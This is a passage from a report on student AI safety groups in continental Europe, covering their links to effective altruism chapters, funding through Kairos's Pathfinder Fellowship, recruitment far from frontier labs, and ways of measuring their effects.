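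More academics on the continent now work on safety than when the Dutch organisers drew up their list. The mAI alignment lab in Bonn studies how people could supervise AI by breaking complex tasks into smaller ones, a subject that would divide easily into student projects. In Saarbrücken, Saarland University's *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* (2025) introduced students to research on safety problems, including attacks on language models, the same winter the student group started.

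Tübingen has the largest concentration of researchers among these cities, though most of its places are for people further into their careers. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists four PhD students in the group of Maksym Andriushchenko, who did his PhD at EPFL. The institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* announced a British grant that will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. These are some of the jobs that the Dutch organisers found missing, but there are only five of them for the several hundred people who take a course each year.

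Students who are not ready for a PhD have fewer routes into supervised research. In *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi*, Abdelnabi expects to hire one or two students, mainly through graduate schools, and considers other applicants mostly for short projects or visits. *Become Involved* lists AISIG's research and discussion groups in Groningen, including one on mechanistic interpretability, and students anywhere can apply to remote programmes such as SPAR. Local lecturers are still worth asking first about a thesis on AI safety, since those Bereska approached in Amsterdam were more open to the subject than he had expected.

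## Ties to effective altruism chapters and funders

Many groups have gone to effective altruism (EA) for help with things like paying for food and replacing organisers who graduate. Lecturers can supervise a thesis but are unlikely to provide this kind of help. In some cities, the local EA chapter started the AI safety group or still includes it. In others, the two share only a founder or an office.

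### Four kinds of tie

Safe AI Lausanne has the closest tie because it is a commission, or sub-unit, of EA Lausanne, a non-profit association under the Swiss Civil Code. Safe AI Lausanne links to EA Lausanne's statutes on its website and shows none of its own, so it probably has no separate legal existence. If EA Lausanne dissolved, the commission would have to become an association itself or find another parent.

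EA members in Bonn, Utrecht and Delft each started a separate AI safety group. EA Bonn called its reading group a "spin-off" and held the first meeting in the university's law building. By spring 2023, EA Utrecht's group had 22 participants, many of them master's students in AI, and had taught two rounds of AI Safety Fundamentals. One of its alumni later launched ENAIS, the network behind AI Safety Collab. The EA team in Delft launched the Delft AI Safety Initiative. A spin-off can outlive the chapter that started it once it has its own organisers, though Bonn's group may never have had them.

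Jelle Donders founded EA Eindhoven, EA Tilburg and an AI safety group in each city. Donders spent a gap year between two degrees on community building, with a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The groups split the teaching, with the technical course in Eindhoven and the governance course at EA Tilburg. In 2023, Donders also led an online talk and live Q&A with OpenAI researchers. HenningB and Herbert report that it drew more than 1,500 people across Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen. One founder with a grant and a free year can evidently do a great deal, but all four groups lose an organiser when that person moves on.

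Zurich AI Safety is separate from EA Switzerland but uses its services. Both work at PEAKS, a Zurich coworking space, alongside Apollo Research. EA Switzerland also provides career advice, mainly through its Impact Cohort, which runs about three times a year, according to *EA Switzerland is Hiring* (Jentzen, 2026). Each participant spends four weeks on one goal with light support, and those who make progress join a smaller group with more coaching. Marcel Steimke, who posted Zurich AI Safety's first call for a director in 2025, was EA Switzerland's office and community manager by 2026. Without EA Switzerland, the group could continue, but it would have to rent desks and find its own careers advisers.

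### Amsterdam's less visible ties

PhD students founded Amsterdam's group. Stoop doesn't mention EA in the article on the group's first year, and AI Safety Amsterdam names only the university as an affiliation, so the group may have no EA ties.

Earlier events make that unlikely. In spring 2023, EA Amsterdam was already offering AGI Safety Fundamentals and a governance course. It was also working with a few PhD students to get an AI safety course into the university's programme, and preparing to launch its own AI initiative. A group called AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam appeared that September. It may have been the same project, or the PhD students may have started it separately with some help from the chapter. The chapter's earlier teaching would also explain why the group reported so many course completions soon after its founding. HenningB and Herbert, who works for EA Netherlands, called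 the Dutch groups at their forum, including Amsterdam's, "EA-adjacent".

More recently, according to the national organisation EA Netherlands, a marketing professional attended one of its rationality workshops, took its introductory course, and within months had co-founded "the revival of an AI safety community group in Amsterdam". The group is presumably AI Safety Amsterdam, which would mean it lapsed for a while after its first anniversary. The Amsterdam group has no formal tie to EA, but people who came to it through EA helped to restart it and probably helped to start it. Other groups that don't mention EA on their websites may have similar histories.

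### The argument for separating

An organiser who planned to build a European network from Zurich has argued that AI safety and EA should be more separate communities. The first reason is that organisers can't advertise an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference, even if it is full of talks on AI safety, so people who have never heard of EA have little reason to come.

The organiser also worried about EA itself. Its chapters are supposed to be "cause-neutral", meaning that members compare problems and choose where they can do the most good. If meetings focus mostly on AI, someone better suited to another cause may leave. Jentzen's account partly supports this worry, since most of the career changes that EA Switzerland's cohort had brought about were in AI safety. But participants may simply have wanted those jobs, and the programme remains open to people interested in biosecurity,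 global health and other causes.

A defender of the present arrangement could reply that AI is now so important that even a neutral chapter should promote it above everything else. The organiser answers that humanity has to avoid every existential threat, including the less likely ones, so people should divide their attention roughly in proportion to the risks. But someone who thinks AI accounts for nine tenths of the total risk could follow this rule and still run an EA chapter that is hard to distinguish from an AI safety group.

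The only likely disadvantage the organiser saw was that two sets of offices, events and staff cost more than one. The communities would still send people to each other.

Donders objected to a related proposal to introduce newcomers to existential risk before EA's general principles, because people who learn the conclusion without the reasoning that led to it may find it harder to change their minds, and a movement built that way could become dogmatic. This is a reason to teach people how to compare causes, but the teaching doesn't have to come from an EA chapter. A safety group can put critics of AI risk on its reading list even if an EA chapter leaves them off. Donders also thought that nobody should have to "buy into EA" to work on a particular problem, and founded separate safety groups in both cities.

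### The argument for staying close

EA already has much of what a new group lacks, such as office space. EA Netherlands runs an office in Amsterdam with eight workstations and 36 to 39 different users a month, some of them AI safety researchers. The 24 respondents to a September 2025 survey reported gaining an average of three productive hours a day by working there. That sounds high, and people who didn't find the office useful had probably stopped coming before the survey.

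Support from experienced organisers may help student groups more than office space. EA Netherlands supports about 40 organisers in around 16 local groups with individual mentoring, quarterly meetings and an annual retreat. It reports that most of its university groups handed over to new boards in 2025. Student safety groups are most at risk during these handovers, and a group outside the EA network needs someone else to remind it to look for successors.

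EA chapters can also supply the first members. EA Germany counted 29 active local groups in its report for 2024, with between 5 and 50 active members each. The largest were in Berlin, Munich and Aachen. A founder who already knows ten people worried about AI could quickly start a reading group. But Munich still has no student safety group on record, so a large chapter is not enough without someone to start a safety group.

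EA Netherlands describes a mathematics graduate who took technical AI safety training, found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to the EA network, and was later hired as a researcher. The graduate thought the career change would have been unlikely without the coworking space and the people there, because the Netherlands had so few junior jobs in the field. EA Netherlands chose this story for a summary of a grant application and does not claim it is typical.

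### Whom each kind of group reaches

*AI safety university groups* (2022) made the strongest early claim for separate groups, arguing that AI safety courses attract many students whom general EA outreach would miss. The words "effective altruism" suggest nothing about AI to an ordinary computer science student. But the post also said that a club's name made little difference overall, and all but three of the groups it listed had EA in their names. Its claim was therefore mostly about the subject of the course, and it rested on a single term's experience in Britain and North America.

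A group can evidently belong to an EA chapter and still hold an event with wide appeal. One example is *AI Horizons*, a panel that Safe AI Lausanne held at EPFL in March 2024. It had 72 registrations, and the speakers included two EPFL professors, one of them the president of the Swiss Science Council. The invitation mentioned EA Lausanne only in a line near the end.

EA conferences are harder to present in this way. gergo (2025) wrote in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* that people interested in AI safety but not in EA often assumed these conferences weren't for them. He had seen several cases, and asked organisers to tell their members they would be welcome. This supports the Zurich organiser's point about publicity, although it comes from one person's observations.

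The Dutch evidence gives less support to the idea that an AI safety label brings in new people. EA Netherlands held three AI safety coworking days in 2025, with 44 attendees in total, of whom only 9%, or about four people, were new to EA. At an event on women's empowerment, which it held with partner organisations from other fields, 54% of the 26 attendees were new. EA Netherlands attributed the difference to the partners' own networks. Coworking days mainly suit people who already work on AI safety, however, so they are poor evidence of whether a beginners' course would attract newcomers. For a student group, a lecturer might play the same role as a partner organisation. According to Stoop, the Amsterdam safety group grew through its efforts to get the subject into courses and through word of mouth on the science campus.

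Advertising can also widen an audience without a name change. After EA Netherlands began paying for social media promotion, the share of people on its introductory course who had heard of EA but never engaged with it rose from 41% to 64%.

AIS Collab Germany advised organisers to recruit beyond EA networks. The advice is sensible and came from people who had seen who applied, but they hadn't compared recruiting within those networks with recruiting outside them. The next round attracted far more applicants with what AI Safety Collab called "minimal outreach", mainly through established local groups, so existing networks still had people to recruit. Organisers could learn more by asking every applicant whether they had contact with EA beforehand. If nearly everyone said yes, the group would know that its separate name wasn't bringing in outsiders.

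Until someone collects those answers, Zurich's arrangement looks like the best one for a new group to copy. The group there has its own name and can advertise its events to anyone, while EA Switzerland provides advice and community.

### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

Open Philanthropy used to pay organisers of university AI safety groups through its University Organizer Fellowship. In July 2025, it closed the fellowship and handed the funding of most of these groups to Kairos. It had already handed the funding of EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports chapters around the world. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the groups' value had not changed, but it wanted other organisations to run its small grants where possible and thought organisers would benefit from more active support than it had given them.

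*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced the replacement. Pathfinder is only for groups that focus on AI safety or AI policy, and EA groups have to apply to CEA instead. Members of an EA chapter therefore have a practical reason to set up a separate safety group, which can approach a different funder. The two systems are still related, because Pathfinder's mentoring grew out of the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which began in CEA's Groups Team before Kairos took it over.

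A new group first gets $500. Its organisers then draw up a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to decide on longer-term funding for meals, room bookings and other expenses. Most organisers work unpaid, because only selected graduate students can receive a stipend for their time. Groups without a legal entity get a card with a spending limit from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles the money for them. Students therefore don't need to found an association first or put grant money in their personal bank accounts.

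Mentors have usually run a university group for at least a year, and Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* asks them to be available for three weekly one-hour calls. Organisers who no longer need mentoring can apply for money alone at any time and get an answer within a month, but Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* normally requires them to have completed Pathfinder or its predecessor. An experienced organiser in Delft or Groningen who had completed neither would probably have to accept a mentor first.

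Applications for the latest round, in autumn 2026, closed on 28 July and the programme started on 7 August, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*. Organisers had to apply individually, spend about an hour on the form and record answers to two questions. Ogar (2026) writes in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* that applicants had to lead a university group or plan to found one, and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. They could live anywhere. The timetable suits German groups reasonably well because lectures in Germany start in October, which would have given organisers two months to prepare.

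Continental Europe probably accounts for a small share of the organisers in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, but Kairos publishes no figure for the region. For autumn 2025, it gave the number of countries but didn't list them. By the second half of 2026, the programme had grown to more than 100 organisers a term. Turin is the only continental university among those whose organisers praise the programme on its website.

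Efforts to found new groups have concentrated on the United States. Kairos funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, for which Chin and Rodskog were seeking potential founders, and all 36 universities on its priority list are American. The organisers said this was because they had limited capacity and knew American campuses, but they accept suggestions from abroad and expect to expand. For now, a student in Lund or Munich can apply to Pathfinder but is unlikely to hear from anyone looking for a founder there. That could change if Kairos carries out its plan to pay regional organisers to support several groups each, and bases one in Europe.

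### Unpaid in Berlin, salaried in Zurich

AI Safety Berlin launched in early 2025 without funding. Its organisers told gergo's readers that they were working "entirely in a personal capacity" and would accept money but weren't yet looking for it. They didn't have to report to anyone, but they could only work on the group outside their jobs or studies. Berlin's volunteers no longer have to provide everything themselves. For example, SAIGE held a talk there on 28 April 2026 about the kinds of people AI safety organisations need.

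Zurich AI Safety's volunteers decided that they needed a paid director. When Steimke posted the first call in 2025, the group had no money for the position and was applying for funding with EA Switzerland. It hoped to pay 65,000 to 85,000 francs a year and was also willing to help a good candidate apply for a personal grant. By March 2026, the group had secured the money and advertised a full-time, 14-month position at 75,000 francs a year, starting in May.

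The salary comes to 87,500 francs over the whole contract, which is more than Kairos would need to give 170 new groups their first $500. The Zurich group's director would advise students and professionals individually, make sure that volunteers did what they had promised, and step in when they didn't. The director would also have to raise money to keep the organisation going after the first grant. The hiring process ended with an hour's call with the "main funder", which the group didn't name.

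There is no public record of who got the job. The director's tasks included organising the group's first retreat, and Zurich AI Safety scheduled a community retreat for 24 to 26 July 2026 at a youth hostel in Richterswil, on Lake Zurich. The same month, Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann (2026) announced in *Save the date* a two-day conference at ETH Zurich for 7 and 8 November, hoping for more than 300 participants and promising more organising capacity than the year before. Both plans would fit with a director having started in May, but the conference announcement doesn't show that Zurich AI Safety had filled the post, because two of the three people who made it worked for EA Switzerland.

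### A small number of funders

Since the handover, Kairos has chosen the groups, but most of the money still comes from the same funder. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 from Open Philanthropy in October 2024, nine months before the handover, for Kairos's work with AI safety groups. In the second half of 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $50 million over two years to Kairos for all its programmes. Kairos thanked its funder for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Coefficient Giving can thus influence student groups that have never dealt with it directly.

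Separating from EA wouldn't make a group financially independent of this network. EA Netherlands gets most of its money through CEA's programmes. Of the 24 people in its office survey, 17 had received money from EA-aligned funders, a category that includes Coefficient Giving, which also funds BlueDot Impact. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in recruiting students, a safety group could lose its budget at the same time as the local EA chapter gave up its office and BlueDot cut places. On a smaller scale, EA Germany has already gone from the equivalent of four full-time staff in 2023 to 2.7, partly because of a funding shortage.

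Kairos's rapid growth is also a risk. It had three staff in January 2026 and planned to have 18 by the end of the year. In replies to its announcement, one reader warned against growing too quickly, and another thought Kairos was taking on too many new projects at once. If it had to cut back after the two years, groups far from its American base might be among the easiest to drop.

The effect of losing a grant depends on what the group spends it on. Students who spend theirs on pizza could still meet in a free seminar room without it. Zurich's paid director post is much more vulnerable. If the director started in May 2026 as planned, the contract runs out at the end of June 2027, and the group will need new funding well before then. Berlin's volunteers had no grant in 2025, but they could run out of time, as the organiser in Uppsala did.

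Universities are one possible source of support outside the effective altruism network. Utrecht University gave a grant to a student group on alternative proteins that came out of EA Utrecht, and the University of Amsterdam recognised the city's EA chapter and gave it flexible office space. An AI safety group could ask its university for similar support. A room and a few hundred euros a year would replace most of what Pathfinder gives a new group, except for the mentor.

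## Recruiting students where no frontier lab is nearby

A university can give a safety group a room and some money, but it can rarely introduce students to people who work at a frontier lab. Groups close to a lab would seem to have an advantage that a grant can't replace. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A nearby lab supplies a student group with speakers, internships, referrals to jobs and visible examples of careers in the field.
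2. Most universities in continental Europe have no lab nearby.
3. Groups at those universities therefore have to recruit differently.

The conclusion also depends on groups near a lab recruiting through it. If they attract members with the same free dinners and beginners' courses as other groups, distance from a lab makes little difference to recruitment, though it may still matter when members later look for work.

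### What the labs have in each city

Whether a student group has a frontier lab nearby depends on which kinds of office count. At a company's headquarters, students might meet anyone from safety researchers to recruiters. A research office employs people who build or study models, but often in only one or two areas. A sales office mainly serves customers, but it usually has some policy and communications staff. A student who wants to do alignment research would gain little from a sales office, though one studying AI governance could learn a lot from the policy staff.

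No city in continental Europe has a frontier lab presence comparable to San Francisco's or London's. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI also plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*, OpenAI had about 200 staff in London when it leased its new office, which is in the same district as Google DeepMind.

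Zurich comes closest to having a frontier lab. Anthropic hired Neil Houlsby from Google DeepMind to lead its office there, which it calls "research-focused". Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026) reports that the company is due to move into 2,500 square metres in a historic post office building, with about 150 workplaces. Google DeepMind also has safety jobs in the city, including one advertised in May 2026 on the team responsible for the safety of its Gemini models. OpenAI started its Zurich office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, according to heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Security Operations Manager*, lists Zurich as a city the Paris security team may have to support, but doesn't show how much research OpenAI does there now.

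Anthropic and OpenAI both have offices in Munich, but neither company presents its office as a research centre. OpenAI (2025) said its German team would support businesses, developers and academic institutions and work with governments. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets up shop in Munich* reported that the planned jobs were in sales, development, communications and policy. Anthropic's *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* described both offices as hubs for "commercial growth, policy collaboration, and partnership development". It also said the company's European staff would include researchers, so a few may work in Paris or Munich.

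OpenAI opened its first office in continental Europe in Paris (OpenAI, 2024), and its head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa works there, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026). Mistral, also based in Paris, trains its own language models. They are not among the most capable, so Mistral isn't a frontier lab in the sense used here, but a student could still learn a lot there about how a company trains a large model. Even so, some French students have found no relevant internships.

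OpenAI plans to open its first Nordic office in Stockholm in 2027. *OpenAI flyttar in* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the office will focus on building closer relations with Swedish companies and developers. Anthropic (2026) announced its Milan office in May and listed five others in Europe: London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. A Madrid office followed in September to promote the company's business in Spain, according to Economía Digital's *Anthropic, el gigante de la IA, aterriza en España y elige Madrid* (2026). Anthropic runs its Nordic and Benelux sales from London.

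| City | Anthropic | OpenAI | Student safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Research office | Office, current size not known | Yes, though it also serves professionals |
| Munich | Sales, policy and partnerships | Sales, development, communications and policy | None on record |
| Paris | Sales, policy and partnerships | Regional head's office | One, with little on record |
| Stockholm | None | Due in 2027 | None on record |
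| Copenhagen | None | None | None on record |
| Amsterdam | None | None on record | Yes |
| Delft | None | None on record | Yes |
| Groningen | None | None on record | Yes |

Delft and Groningen are clearer examples than Amsterdam of cities with no frontier lab nearby. Amsterdam is a capital with a large technology industry, so a lab could plausibly open a sales office there, as OpenAI is doing in Stockholm. Groningen is about two hours from Amsterdam by train and has no such prospect.

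The second premise is therefore true of research offices and less true of offices in general. But there is no consistent link between a nearby office and an active student group. Munich has offices of two labs but no student safety group on record, while the Netherlands has the densest cluster of groups but no office of either company on record. Zurich's group began holding public events in 2022, two years before Anthropic announced its office there. Google already employed AI researchers in the area, so Zurich was never wholly without a lab, but the Dutch groups show that students can start a group and recruit members without a lab nearby. This doesn't settle whether a nearby lab helps members afterwards.

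### What students get from a nearby lab

Houlsby made the case for proximity in an interview for Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, saying that near ETH Zurich "you can meet AI researchers over a beer". Greater Zurich Area is an agency that persuades companies to move to the region, so it had an interest in publishing the remark. The claim is still plausible, and a chance meeting might lead a student to an internship.

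The public record doesn't show that Zurich AI Safety gets many speakers this way. In a job advertisement describing the Zurich AI Safety Day, the group named three of the 20 or more organisations that sent representatives: the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. None is a frontier lab. Lab employees may well have been among the other representatives, but the group would probably have mentioned Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the advertisement if either had taken a prominent part.

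Groups with no lab nearby have still hosted lab researchers. AI Safety Saarland opened with a talk by an alignment researcher from Anthropic, and Utrecht's group hosted an Anthropic research fellow. Speakers can travel by train or join by video, so finding someone to invite is harder than arranging the talk. Organisers can meet potential speakers at conferences.

Jobs at a nearby research office may not help most members much. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* advertised a job in Zurich working on the stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The team mainly works on multimodal models, which handle images and other material besides text. Sample projects included making training faster and running it on thousands of chips. Another, visualising what happens inside a model, is close to interpretability, but most of the projects would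 make models more capable. Applicants needed a record of building complex systems and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, preferably a master's or doctorate.

Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) is closer to what a safety group's members want. The researcher would make Gemini harder to misuse for serious harm, design tests for unsafe behaviour and correct that behaviour through training. But Google DeepMind asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and significant experience of post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a finished model behaves. A student who had just finished an introductory course would be years from qualifying. Internships may have lower requirements, and a PhD student at ETH could be a strong candidate for either job.

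Proximity should help most with referrals, since employees are more likely to recommend someone they have met. There is no public record of how often this happens in Zurich. The group planned to have a career adviser who would connect people with the research programmes MATS, SPAR and ERA and with BlueDot Impact. None of the four is run by a frontier lab, and organisers in Groningen can recommend them too.

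The evidence is strongest for visible careers. *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers salaries of up to 680,000 francs a year in Zurich. The article appeared in November 2026, about a week after the company's record stock market flotation. Computer science students in the city can now see that AI research pays extremely well, though fewer will realise from this that some of it is safety research.

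### How groups manage without one

Few students in Amsterdam knew there was an AI safety group to join, because the subject was so new that the university's AI courses didn't include it. Bereska, one of the organisers, personally asked lecturers whether AI safety could be included in their courses. He told Stoop that he wasn't sure anyone had managed this before, because lecturers and committees usually settle the curriculum among themselves.

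A lecture on AI risk in a standard course reaches everyone enrolled, not only the students curious enough to respond to a poster or attend an evening talk. It also comes with the lecturer's authority, and it can continue after the group's organisers graduate if the lecturer keeps the topic. However, the lecturer, rather than the group, decides what to say about catastrophic risk and how long to spend on it.

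It isn't clear how much of the group's growth came from these courses, because the group also met people in other ways. By November 2023, it had held a panel of professors on AI risk and weekly lunches on the subject at the university, according to HenningB and Herbert. Organisers could find out which method worked by asking each new member how they heard of the group.

Remote talks can reach far more people at once. The 2023 session with OpenAI researchers drew more than 1,500 people across the four Dutch universities, an average of at least 375 at each. Far fewer people had completed a course with any of the Dutch groups by November 2023. The four groups shared one set of speakers, and none had to pay for flights. OpenAI's name probably attracted much of the audience, since ChatGPT was already famous less than a year after its release.

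The local organisers still had to recruit members from the audience. At a similar session in Ulm, in southern Germany, the organisers planned a 25-minute introduction to AI safety before the stream, followed by a short talk on what students could do and small discussions over free drinks. Students who might never contact an OpenAI researcher could at least meet someone local. Nobody has published how many of the Dutch audience went on to take a course, but 2% would have been 30 people, enough for about four cohorts.

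A regional conference has some of the advantages of both remote talks and in-person meetings. The Zurich AI Safety Day had about 200 participants and 20 organisations. Participants could compare employers and research programmes in a day, and someone from Lausanne or Munich had to travel only once. A five-person committee in Delft would struggle to organise a similar event alone, and even together the Dutch groups lacked the capacity to work on the national event they wanted.

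Zurich's conference is an odd example of a substitute for a nearby lab, because Zurich has more lab researchers than any other continental city. Local companies and universities may have been part of its appeal. But the three organisations that Zurich AI Safety chose to name suggest that a conference can attract a large audience without featuring frontier labs most prominently. Organisers in Amsterdam, which has good transport links and several groups nearby, could probably hold a similar conference if they had the staff.

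Remote mentoring replaces what students might otherwise get from an internship. Through SPAR, they apply to join a mentor's research project and work on it remotely part-time, so someone in Groningen can have a supervisor in California. This partly makes up for the shortage of local supervisors, but a student who spends three months on calls with one mentor may still meet few potential employers. A student group also doesn't control admissions, and its members compete with applicants from elsewhere. It can help by telling students about deadlines, reading draft applications and giving participants somewhere to discuss their projects.

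Professionals at other technology companies can fill some of that gap. Zurich AI Safety wanted its paid director to advise these professionals, especially those at Google, on moving into AI safety. They already have skills that take students years to learn. Some might change jobs, and others might stay but mentor a student or give a talk. The group would then be recruiting from the company, whereas the argument about distance starts from the company helping the group. Google is also a special case because it owns Google DeepMind.

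Groups elsewhere could approach local technology companies. A group near Eindhoven, for example, could approach ASML, which makes the machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced processors. An ASML engineer might know little about alignment but a lot about whether governments could control the supply of AI chips. Volunteers may find this outreach difficult, however, because few student organisers have several years of professional experience. Zurich AI Safety wanted a director who did, partly to be credible to senior staff.

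### The comparison with MIT

The student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruits beginners much as European groups such as Lausanne's do. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the group's introductory course has eight weekly meetings, no homework, free dinner, and two facilitators for about ten people. The third step of the argument fails for beginners, because a group with unusually good access to lab researchers doesn't recruit newcomers differently.

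The difference comes after the course, when people who have finished it or have equivalent experience can apply for membership. The application takes about an hour. Members can use an office at any time of day, with computing power and research tools. They hold weekly research discussions and can work through the ARENA exercises with paid teaching assistants. They also meet researchers in small groups. Recent guests were Josh Clymer of OpenAI, Aryan Bhatt of the research nonprofit Redwood Research and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

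A small meeting allows closer contact with a guest than the Dutch OpenAI session could. With several hundred people in each room, most couldn't ask a question, and the speakers wouldn't have remembered those who did. Six students around a table can each describe a project, hear what is wrong with it and send the guest a better version later, which might also earn them a referral. MIT AI Alignment says its members and alumni have gone on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the evaluator METR, among others, but doesn't say how many or whether these meetings helped.

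Boston has no frontier lab headquarters either. All three guests' organisations have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so MIT's access to them can't come from being nearby. Prestige is a more likely explanation, because a researcher with one free evening has good reason to spend it with MIT students. Money helps too, since the group can offer an office and paid teachers. Alumni at the labs can recommend students and persuade colleagues to visit. A group in Groningen could become well funded, but it would need many years to build a similar alumni network.

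The objection needs qualifying because Anthropic has since arrived in the area. Cambridge Day reports that it has leased space for 120 employees at One Kendall Square, close to MIT, and already had about 50 people in the city. Scott Kirsner had earlier found more than 25 Anthropic employees in Massachusetts through LinkedIn, in a column that Stirm Group republished as *These AI startups just made a major bet on Boston's tech talent*. Most of them developed technology, and several had recently finished doctorates at MIT or Harvard. Today's members therefore have a lab nearby, but MIT's group was already teaching AGI Safety Fundamentals in spring 2022, and Anthropic's office grew too recently to explain careers that alumni began before then.

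Kirsner also quoted a property executive who wondered whether Anthropic had come to recruit local graduates, which would mean that the lab moved towards the talent. Zurich fits the same pattern. When Anthropic appointed Houlsby, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the Greater Zurich Area that the city was a "natural home" because it was already a centre of AI research. If labs follow talent, strong universities would both attract labs and produce successful safety groups, and the two would appear together even if neither helped the other.

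Being near other members seems to matter more than being near a lab. MIT AI Alignment accepts members from other universities, but only in the Boston area, because it can't properly support people who live further away. European groups could copy its small meetings without being near a lab. If a researcher agrees to give an online lecture, the organiser could also ask them to spend an extra half hour with the five or six members who have started projects.

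### When a lab competes for the same students

A nearby lab might even make recruiting harder, because students interested in AI have limited time and a company can offer them money, equipment and a clear route to a job. In Zurich, Anthropic's pre-training team would be an obvious choice for someone good enough to do safety research. Few student groups could match the company's visibility. Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) describes how Anthropic is building a Swiss network of "ambassadors", researchers and a subsidiary of the telecoms company Swisscom.

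People disagree about whether a safety group should regret losing a member to a lab. Some people take these jobs hoping to make AI safer from the inside, and experience of training large models is useful in safety research. Some current and former Anthropic staff are themselves worried about AI. On the day the company announced its Cambridge lease, Jacob Coxon, a former employee, warned publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with the concern and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He also believed the company was trying its best. A safety group near a lab could give students a place to argue about this before they apply.

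In Munich, a company can reach students before a safety group does. When Anthropic announced its office there, it also promised to support two hackathons by TUM.ai, a student AI organisation at the Technical University of Munich. Another student-led club at the university, Claude Builders Club @ TUM, describes itself as "backed by Anthropic" and runs workshops, meetups and hackathons for people who want to build things with AI.

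Claude Builders Club @ TUM held a one-day hackathon on education on 12 June 2026. In *Builders Club @TUM Hackathon*, the club advertised it to students of all subjects and universities, including people who had never programmed. The winning team would receive $1,500 in credits for using Anthropic's models, and students who came to a meeting the week before could get $25 in credits each. The event was full, with 44 people registered. Most of the safety reading groups and courses that publish registrations had between 7 and 25, though a hackathon with a prize should attract more people than a paper discussion.

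The club competes with safety work mainly for the attention of students who would enjoy either. At its hackathon, the club asked students to build a tutor for people without access to good teaching. That is a worthwhile aim, and the work is more immediately satisfying than reading about deceptive models. Someone who joins may come to think of AI mainly as a tool for building products. But the hackathon took only one afternoon, with three hours for building, and a student could easily attend both kinds of group.

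There is also no evidence that the club has taken members from a safety group, since Munich has no student safety group on record. The more serious possibility is that it occupies energetic students who might otherwise have founded one. But it could also help a future founder by bringing together dozens of students already interested in AI. A joint hackathon on finding failures in language models would suit both the club and a new safety group, although students who depended on Anthropic's credits might be slower to criticise the company.

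Students feel a similar pull in cities without a lab. Bereska complained that the University of Amsterdam, like many other institutions, strongly emphasized breakthroughs that make AI more capable, and that competition among its researchers could make it harder for them to work together. Professors see students every week, supervise their theses, publish papers and help them find jobs, so a department that rewards capability research can draw students towards it as a company can, even though the salary is lower.

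### Testing the effect of distance

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of student groups near labs and far from them. MIT and Groningen differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to mean much. Zurich and Lausanne would be a better pair, because each has a Swiss federal institute of technology with strong engineering students, and Lausanne is about two hours from Zurich by train. Researchers could count applicants to each group's introductory course before and after Anthropic came to Zurich, then calculate:

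effect = (Zurich after − Zurich before) − (Lausanne after − Lausanne before)

Suppose applications rose from 40 to 70 in Zurich and from 30 to 45 in Lausanne. The estimated effect of the lab would be 30 − 15 = 15 extra applicants. Subtracting Lausanne's increase removes growth that both cities shared, such as growth from rising public interest in AI, but not the effect of Zurich's large conference or its plans for a paid director. With only one city on each side of the comparison, any chance local event could also be mistaken for an effect of the lab.

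An experiment could better identify the cause by varying the contact with researchers that a nearby lab is supposed to provide. Organisers could randomly choose ten of 20 groups with no frontier lab nearby to receive two visits a term from a lab researcher, who would meet course graduates six at a time. The other ten would have equally small meetings with the same researchers by video. Six months later, someone outside the groups would ask every participant whether they had started a safety project, internship or job. If the two sets of groups did equally well, physical distance from researchers would probably matter little. Adding ten groups that met safety researchers from ordinary universities would show whether the lab's name made a difference.

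The first version might include 400 people, with 20 in each group. Because members of a group influence each other, they would provide less information than 400 unrelated people. If the correlation between members of the same group is a modest 0.05, the usual correction is to divide 400 by 1 + 19 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 205 people. If 15% of the people in the video groups found relevant work or projects, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the share in the visited groups reached about 32%.

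Tripling the number of participants in each group would lower that threshold only to about 28%, so the researchers would do better to recruit more groups. Kairos could recruit them more easily than any national network, because it already supports organisers at dozens of universities and could randomly assign the visits when it accepts organisers.

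## What is known about the groups' effects

Few groups could run an experiment like that, so most publish whatever data is easiest to collect. A group can claim that people came, that they learned something, that they changed their plans, or that they now work on AI safety. The later outcomes matter more but are harder to credit to the group.

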